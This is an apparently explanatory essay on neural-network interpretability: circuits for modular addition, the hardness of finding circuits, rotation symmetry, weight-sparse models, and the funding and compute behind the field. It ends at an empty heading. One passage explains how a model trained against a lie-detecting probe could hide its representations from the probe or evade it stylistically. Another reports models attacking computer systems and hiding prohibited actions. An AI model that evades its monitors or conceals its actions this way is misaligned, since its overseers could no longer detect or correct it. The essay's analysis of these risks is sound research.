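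Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and did not claim to have proved that understanding them is impossible. They proposed a demanding test for such a language, which is that people should be able to use it to write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training one. Cammarata and colleagues took a small step towards this when they wrote a replacement for part of a vision network by hand.

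### Whether the learning rule counts as an explanation

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through the architecture, loss function and learning rule that produce them. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They argue this partly because such knowledge is more useful. An engineer who knows how a network was trained can change the procedure to build a different network, whereas someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

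This is real understanding of how the network is produced, but not of the computation it learns. The training code is short because it leaves out the data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree contain most of the information. The code, the data and the random starting weights together determine the network. But anyone using them to find out how the model answers a question would have to train it first, and would then have the same unexplained weights as everyone else.

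The learning rule alone also doesn't explain how a particular network works, because the same rule can produce many different networks. The same code can produce a model that processes French or Korean, depending on the training text. Even with the same training data, small changes to a network's design or starting weights can lead it to solve a problem differently, as experiments on modular addition showed. Similarly, a person who understands natural selection knows why animals have working hearts, but still has to study a heart to learn how it pumps blood.

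### A network whose algorithm was recovered

The best case for compression is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network had 512 neurons and, going by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to answer the rest almost perfectly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

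Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. The embedding places each number on a circle, so that a number a has the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. The network stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. The attention and MLP blocks then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

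sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network does this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

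Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The researchers also identified ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

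A few lines of trigonometry can thus approximate what about 227,000 weights compute. A single-frequency formula closely fit 433 of the 512 neurons and described the other 79 less well. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with those from the five-cosine formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula must omit something that makes the network slightly worse at addition. The formula describes the algorithm rather than every number in the network, which is enough for most purposes.

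The network could be described briefly because it had learned the rule. Earlier in training, the same 512 neurons stored memorised answers, and a description of the network at that stage might have had to include much of the table. Networks trained without a penalty on large weights, or some similar constraint, memorised the answers and never learned the rule. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task solved by a single circuit, and that larger models have more and bigger circuits.

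Recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another, can learn the same method. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes one that adds by combining frequencies. Changing its weights confirmed that its accuracy depends on those frequencies.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found that the explanation did not apply to every similar network. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it treated every token alike. This network also placed numbers on circles, but then used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

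The Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle, which gives the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 12 and 5 all add up to 5, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the region closest to a line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network works out which pair of slices the midpoint is in. It needs only absolute values for this, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

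For a single circle, the two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, as is that of 2 and 8, though their sums are different. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the one-circle scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Other networks used several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, or more complex methods without circles.

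If even modular addition has this many solutions, a researcher can't assume that an explanation of one model will fit the next. But later work suggests that the variety depends partly on the level of detail at which networks are compared. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons in one representation as a single object and compared hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention use the same algorithm and have equivalent representations.

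*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the common algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify a whole number below 35 from its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. In one Pizza network, a neuron that responded strongly to some number also did so to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to numbers about 4 apart. Other groups use other spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. Clock networks work in the same way at this level of description. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that the circles, too, recur across many studies of modular addition.

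Both sides may be right. One short summary seems to cover a whole family of networks, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to summarise larger ones. But predicting which sums will be hardest for a particular network still requires knowing about the factor that becomes zero for opposite numbers.

### Arithmetic in language models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for what *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls "human-understandable algorithms". Work on arithmetic in language models raises the possibility that sometimes there is no single algorithm to find. These models pick up arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and they have much else to learn.

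In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced the neurons that several language models use for simple sums. They found a sparse set of important neurons, each acting as a rough rule that responds to a pattern in the numbers and promotes answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, for instance, one neuron might promote answers between 80 and 90 and another answers ending in 5. Neither neuron can do the sum alone, but both promote 85. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that an unordered collection of such rules, a "bag of heuristics", explains most of the models' accuracy.

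Each rule is easy to state, but the full procedure is just the list of rules. To predict which sums a model will get wrong, a researcher would have to work out which rules apply to each sum and how strongly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are generally hopeful about explanation, acknowledge that models sometimes rely on memorised answers or faulty heuristics, and that describing these may not explain how the model generalises in any interesting way.

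A bag of heuristics is still more compressible than a random table. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into a handful of types, such as those that respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, so one can at least summarise the kinds of rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a rather different conclusion in 2025, proposing that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. If so, what looks like a bag of rules in single neurons may look more like one procedure in groups of neurons.

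Arithmetic should be an easy case, because a short procedure exists and researchers only need to check whether the model uses it. Nobody knows of a short procedure for judging whether a letter sounds sincere, and there may be only a long list of rough rules.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network has a short explanation, researchers may be unable to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed mathematically how the time needed to answer various questions about an MLP grows with its size.

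A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that produces the same output as the full network on a given input when all the other neurons are removed. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets, too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it. But a method that quickly found one in every network would also quickly solve many other problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

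The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches a model on a test dataset but not on other inputs.

The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size, under any of the five standard notions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues tried. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activations, copied from a run on another input, produce the output for that input. These two searches are idealised versions of experiments that interpretability researchers do all the time.

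Other questions are easy, such as which neurons fire above some threshold for every input in one group and below it for every input in another. It is also easy to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to that output. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, which discards components whose removal has little effect, is good at finding circuits of this kind, and that this is why its circuits often include superfluous parts.

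These worst-case proofs imply that no fast method works on every network, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as is usually believed. The hard cases may be networks that encode difficult puzzles, and gradient descent might rarely or never produce networks like these. Adolfi and colleagues mention that programs for satisfiability, an NP-complete problem in logic, work reasonably well in practice, and that researchers could translate the single-input versions of the paper's questions into that problem. Their definition of a circuit requires the same output as the full network, and they leave open whether allowing small errors would make the search easier.

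Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing methods give inconsistent results and often find unfaithful circuits. That is a reason for caution, though the methods could also be failing for reasons unrelated to how hard the problem is. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations were periodic and worked out why, without having to search through sets of neurons.

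The proofs don't support the premise that a network's knowledge is incompressible, because small circuits can be hard to find even in a network that has them. Even after a small circuit is found, it is only a list of neurons, which someone still has to explain.

### A trillion pairs of neurons

Neurons also affect one another. Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's audit, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million in all. They form about 1.3 trillion pairs and about 700,000 trillion groups of three. A person who spent one second on each pair would need more than 42,000 years.

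Pairs matter because neurons can interact. Two neurons interact if the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose either of two neurons can promote the answer "John". Removing one changes almost nothing, but removing both ruins the answer, so a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters. A computer that ran a thousand such tests per second would need over 40 years to test every pair on a single prompt.

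However, the number of pairs makes the problem look worse than it is. There are about 40 times as many pairs as weights in the model, and all the interactions follow from those weights, so the interactions can't be 1.3 trillion independent facts. The 3,510 transistors in the Atari-era chip form over six million pairs, and students learn how the chip works without studying those pairs.

Most pairs of neurons may not interact enough to matter. Neurons in the same layer can't affect each other while the model processes a given token, though this rules out less than 2% of pairs. Most neurons also contribute little at any one moment, which rules out many more. But inneratom-ai estimated that a smaller Qwen3 model needs 187,000 neurons for a typical token. If so, those neurons still form about 17 billion pairs, too many for a person to go through, and the next token may need different neurons.

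A layered explanation could reduce it further, just as an explanation of the chip can use registers and adders in place of transistors. People designed the chip in layers, but training can produce a similar structure. The 512 neurons in the modular addition network form 130,816 pairs, but Nanda and colleagues sorted most of the neurons into five groups, each of which contributes a wave at its own frequency. The output adds these waves together, and understanding this doesn't require examining the pairs.

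Lillicrap and Kording doubt that layering will work as well for complex tasks. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may differ from the others and reflect what the animal has learned since birth. Similarly, a language model's neurons for the Titanic and for Colorado aren't interchangeable. Layered explanations are therefore more likely to work where many neurons contribute to one computation than where each stores a separate piece of knowledge.

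Computers could also hold explanations that are too long for people. Twenty-word descriptions of each pole of each neuron in Qwen3-32B would total about 65 million words, which is far too much for a person to read but easy for a computer to search. Lillicrap and Kording think a future AI might understand networks that humans never will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about people, but their stronger principle of explanatory optimism assumes that people have enough time and can use memory devices and other tools.

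A person could then ask the computer what a model would do in some situation and test the answer against the model. That might be enough to find the cause of a particular mistake. It would be harder to rely on the computer to establish that a model has no dangerous behaviour anywhere, because nobody could read the whole account to check for omissions. If the computer were itself running a large neural network, people would have to rely on one system they don't fully understand to check another.

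## The view that training never rewards readability

Even a network with a short description can be very hard to read, because ordinary training does nothing to make it easy. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network gives for the next token, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every text have the same loss, even if one has a much more orderly internal structure.

A readable network usually has many equivalents that compute the same thing but are hard to read. On this view, it is unsurprising that training, which doesn't reward readability, produces one that is hard to read. Researchers would need to change the training or the network's design, as well as build better tools for studying the result.

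### Rotating the residual stream

The easiest place to prove that the loss ignores readability is the residual stream. Let R be a table of numbers that rotates vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose Rᵀ reverses the rotation, so applying both changes nothing. Now add the rotation to every table of weights that writes to the stream, including the embedding, and the reverse rotation to every table that reads from it, including the unembedding:

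W_write → R W_write

W_read → W_read Rᵀ

The stream x is a sum of everything written to it, so it becomes Rx. A block that reads from it then computes

(W_read Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_read x

which is what it computed before. Every neuron and attention head therefore gets the same input as before, and the final scores are the same. The rotation has to be the same throughout the network, as *ARO* (2026) points out, because all the layers share one stream.

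Transformers also normalise the stream before each block reads it, which complicates the argument slightly. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, so the order of rotating and dividing doesn't matter. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. These scales depend on the axes, but one can multiply them into the table that reads the result before rotating.

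An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries before dividing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so a rotation can change the result. *SliceGPT* (2024) avoids the problem by moving the subtraction into neighbouring tables of weights, which leaves an equivalent network that uses RMSNorm and can be rotated freely.

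To see how a rotation affects readability, suppose a stream has two entries. The first is 1 if the text is in French, the second is 1 if the current noun is plural, and each is otherwise 0. A later neuron that depends on whether the text is in French reads the stream with weights (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, its weights become (0.71, 0.71).

| Text | Original stream | Rotated stream | What the neuron reads, before and after |
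|---|---|---|---|
| French, singular | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Not French, plural | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| French, plural | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 |

In the original network, the first entry means "French". In the rotated one, French is an even mixture of both entries, and a researcher who recorded only the first would find zero for French plurals. Both networks have the same loss. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, but that doesn't favor the original network either, because (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a rotation has about 8.4 million independent angles, and almost any choice of them would mix the concepts.

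Since the rotation can be chosen freely, one could also train a model as usual and then rotate its stream so that each concept lies on its own axis. This would work for the two concepts in the example, but it can't work if the superposition hypothesis is right and the stream represents more concepts than it has entries.

### What happens in trained models

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tried the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. The loss was about 3.02, and the rotation raised it on average by much less than it varies between models with different random starting weights. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models did as well as an ordinary one, so transformers don't need the stream's axes to mean anything.

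But the axes of an ordinary trained model turned out to be special. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if training had chosen the axes at random. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They mainly suspected Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam scales the change to each weight separately, using that weight's past gradients, so its results depend on the axes. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and reverse the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

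Even where the loss doesn't favour one internal representation over another, the training procedure as a whole may. This helps interpretability only a little, because an entry with extreme values needn't represent anything a person would recognise.

Separate training runs also seem to end up with different rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, trained from different starting weights. An SAE trained on one copy failed completely on the others. After a single rotation aligned the two streams, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. If the result holds for larger models, some of the apparent differences between networks are only differences in coordinates, which researchers can correct with one matrix multiplication.

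### Why neurons escape the rotation

The same trick fails inside an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons whose weighted sums are 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If you first rotate the two sums by 45 degrees, you get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Reversing the rotation then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the network computes something different and will generally have a different loss.

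Training can therefore favour one set of neurons over a rotated version of it, but the favoured neurons aren't necessarily readable. The loss favours the neurons that predict best, which were mixed in the toy networks and in the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues.

### Transformers with most of their weights removed

Researchers have tried for years to design networks that are easier to read. One attempt, introduced in 2022, was the softmax linear unit, an activation function that reduced the average activity of neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that it increased the share of neurons that responded to a single concept without making the model worse. But a neuron's other meanings may have become fainter without disappearing. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026)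 reports that the function's inventors acknowledged this weakness.

In November 2025, OpenAI published a more drastic attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The rotation example shows why this might help. The neuron that reads "French" needs one connection if the concept lies on an axis and two if it is spread over both entries. When the number of connections is limited, spreading concepts out uses up connections that could have lowered the loss elsewhere.

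The models resemble GPT-2, usually have eight layers, and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero. They still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight could become nonzero again if it later grew large enough. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero.

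To test whether the results were easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Every neuron, attention channel and connection point to the stream got an on-off switch, and gradient descent adjusted the switches to lower both the loss on the task and the number of parts left on. Parts that were off stayed fixed at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

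The circuits in a sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One fires for either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The copied signal determines the closing mark.

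Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If this description is right, the extra text in a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A description that predicts an unexpected error is much more convincing than one that only fits the examples it came from.

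These were among the simplest tasks, though, and each of the three circuits that the researchers studied by hand took about a day. The parts in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. For harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several parts that also did other things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

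Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the models one weight at a time. They switched off a weight, found the words whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance on new text while applying to no more than half of that text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably passed. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind.

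### What readable models cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers, so a network gains little speed from having few connections when its nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

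Making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Other researchers have used milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, for instance, reports models with about 416 million parameters in which up to 90% of the weights are zero.

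Limiting how many neurons are active may carry a much smaller penalty than removing weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained small five-layer models on children's stories and let only the eight most active neurons in each layer affect each token. A language model then described 100 neurons and used each description to predict which passages activated that neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Accuracy of predictions |
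|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, a substantial increase but far less than a factor of 100. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Nobody knows whether this holds for a large model trained on the whole range of human writing, which contains many more things to distinguish than children's stories do.

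### Steering training with interpretability tools

Another approach keeps the ordinary design and uses interpretability tools to influence what the model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses an SAE to split the update from each text into labelled parts, such as "maths" and "pirate speech", and wants developers to be able to keep one and discard the other.

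This would make readable parts useful during training, but it doesn't by itself make the model more readable. It also depends on labels being accurate throughout training. According to Goodfire, the meaning of a model's parts can drift as training continues, and this problem is unsolved.

The best-known objection is that a tool can stop working once training optimises against it. Suppose a probe reads a direction in the residual stream to detect false statements, and training penalises the model whenever the probe gives a high reading. The penalty falls if the model makes fewer false statements, but also if it moves the information to a direction the probe doesn't read. The rotation argument proves that this is possible, because one can rotate the stream away from the probe and leave every output unchanged. The model would then make the same false statements, and the probe would no longer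 detect them.

Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the method fail in this way. Deleting the "pirate" direction from each update doesn't work either, because the model eventually learns to express the same thing another way. Goodfire proposes running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that changes in the training model's activations don't affect the probe's readings. In Goodfire's experiments on reducing hallucinations, the method remained effective over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model.

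The frozen copy prevents the model from evading the probe by rotating its internal vectors, but the model could still learn to write false statements in a style that the probe misses. That is harder than rotating a vector, and the results suggest that it didn't happen much in these experiments, but they are Goodfire's own results and cover only one kind of behaviour.

Goodfire also discusses a wider conflict between using interpretability to train models and using it to test them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed using interpretability as a final test of a finished model, but a test is less informative if training has already used it. Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools during training and keeping more thorough ones for the test. This would help only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways, and Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share assumptions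 about how models represent things.

### Watching a network develop

Developers can also save copies of a network during training and study how it changes, without trying to steer it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this "developmental" work as one of six main directions in the field. Comparing these copies can answer questions about how the network reached its final state, which the finished weights don't show.

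For example, the network that learned to add modulo 113 barely changed, by ordinary measures, in the long gap before it suddenly began to get new sums right. Nanda and colleagues took copies saved during training and removed the five frequencies that the finished network uses. Through the gap, this hurt performance on the training sums steadily more with each later copy. The network was therefore already building the general method, and the sudden improvement came when it got rid of the memorised answers. Someone with only the finished network would find little trace of either stage.

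Saved copies could also help settle the dispute over mixed neurons. If Cammarata is right about the "diy" neuron, it should respond to "iy" alone in earlier copies, and each new trigger should resemble an older one. If superposition is the cause, new triggers should often be unrelated to the old ones.

Researchers can also restart training from a saved copy with some of the text removed, to see whether a mechanism still forms. This tests what caused the mechanism, which ablating a neuron after training can't do. The main practical difficulty is having enough saved copies. Korznikov and colleagues released one for every 10% of training, or every 30,000 steps, which is enough to follow slow changes but could easily miss the details of a sudden one.

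### Would developers accept the cost?

No company is likely to make its main model 100 times more expensive to make it readable. A training run that now costs $100 million would cost $10 billion, and the model would also cost more to use. Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and propose using them for research instead.

One of their ideas is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. A developer could build such a sparse partner for only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and keep selling the dense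 model. That would cost far less, but someone would have to show that the two models work in the same way.

Developers might accept a change with smaller drawbacks, particularly one that also improved performance. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that ordinary design improvements can make neurons much more readable, and adding neurons helped a little in Korznikov and colleagues' models. Mixture-of-experts designs, which companies adopted to save computing power, may also help, but the evidence conflicts. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in one such model had a single dominant function, whereas Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which the active units remained polysemantic.

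The rotation argument therefore proves its conclusion for the residual stream but gives only a reason for caution about neurons. If Cammarata's audits are roughly right, training has produced mostly readable neurons even though nobody rewarded readability. Developers could also lose that readability by accident. The loss would immediately show if a new activation function or optimiser made predictions worse, but someone would have to check the neurons to find out whether they had become harder to read.

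## The view that interpretability has had too little effort and access

Checking the neurons of every new model takes people, computing power, time and access to the weights. Some researchers think a shortage of these is the main reason networks are still poorly understood. If they are right, the gap should shrink as companies and governments spend more on interpretability research.

### A race with the models' abilities

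The best-known version of this argument is Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, but only within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. On these estimates, people would use such systems for three to nine years before they could examine them properly.

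Amodei's proposals were meant to shorten that period. He asked more scientists, especially neuroscientists, to join the field and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. He thought even a year would be valuable because the field was moving fast. A year earlier, he wrote, Anthropic could not trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. That example looks weaker now because the millions of concepts were SAE features, and SAEs often split one concept into many pieces.

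### Where the 2027 target stands

Amodei also set a target for Anthropic that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In February 2026 the company adopted a more modest goal. By 1 October, interpretability should add meaningful evidence to its assessment of a new model, beyond what behavioural tests could provide. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was only moderately confident of achieving this. It warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

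On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It reported that all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, include evidence from interpretability. That is progress, but it falls well short of detecting most problems. To show that a tool detects most problems, Anthropic would have to know how many the tool misses.

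One test is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Amodei described an exercise in which several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Anthropic also said in October that it had used deliberately flawed models less than it had intended.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) currently lists no interpretability goals. Anthropic does not seem to have publicly declared the 2027 target met or abandoned.

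Its interpretability team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, much as Google DeepMind's team had done a year earlier.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Anthropic needs people to investigate why its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

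Anthropic needs interpretability more than it did in 2025, but its team spends less of its time trying to fully understand neural networks. This somewhat supports the view that too little effort is the problem, since progress will be slow if two leading teams have turned to other work. But they may have done so partly because progress was already slow.

### How many people and how much money

There seems to be no dated count of interpretability researchers. One estimate from 2025 put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 600, twice as many as in 2022, but interpretability is only one part of that work. The estimate is also of little use for counting academics who study networks for other reasons. Amodei wrote that the field needs many more academics and independent researchers, and complained of cultural resistance in universities. As an example, he cited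 a report, which he did not claim to have confirmed, that the ICML conference had rejected a popular workshop on flimsy grounds.

Funding figures are also uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that interpretability research receives $50–100 million a year worldwide, but this is best treated as a rough guess. Goodfire alone raised $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which is more than 800 times the upper estimate for a year of interpretability research. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the field receives very little of the money that goes into AI.

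### What it takes to record a model

Computing costs are easier to work out. Suppose a researcher wants to record every neuron in Qwen3-32B. The model has 64 layers, according to Partimus' *Qwen3-32B*, and a Qwen3 configuration file shared on Hugging Face gives 25,600 neurons per layer. At two bytes per activation, the recording takes up

64 × 25,600 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes per token

For the 10 billion tokens in the corpus that Tigges and colleagues used, this comes to about 33 petabytes, enough to fill more than 1,600 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. The text itself takes up only about 40 gigabytes, at four bytes per token.

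Researchers can avoid storing most of this:

| What to keep | Size | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron activation | 33 petabytes | Cost |
| The vector that each MLP block reads | 6.6 petabytes | Some recomputation |
| Every activation for a random 0.1% of tokens | 33 terabytes | Misses rare events |
| The 100 strongest activations of each neuron pole | 3.3 gigabytes | Omits weak activations and most combinations of neurons |
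| The text and the weights | about 105 gigabytes | Requires running the model again |

The second option works because each block computes its 25,600 activations from a vector of only 5,120 numbers. Sampling works for common patterns, but a sample of 10 million tokens would almost certainly miss a pattern that occurs once in a billion. The fourth option, which allows ten bytes for each activation and its place in the text, is enough for a first description of a neuron.

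Running the model again is often the best choice, because a network gives the same result each time. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so processing 10 billion tokens with a 30-billion-weight model takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations, excluding the extra attention computation on long texts. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do this in about 18 days. The expense would be very small for a large company, and many university groups could afford it.

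Experiments take more computation than recordings. Switching off each neuron in turn on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would require processing about 164 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. That is feasible, but testing every pair of neurons is not. The computation required therefore limits some kinds of experiment, but it doesn't explain why researchers struggle to interpret the recordings they can already make.

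### What outsiders can examine

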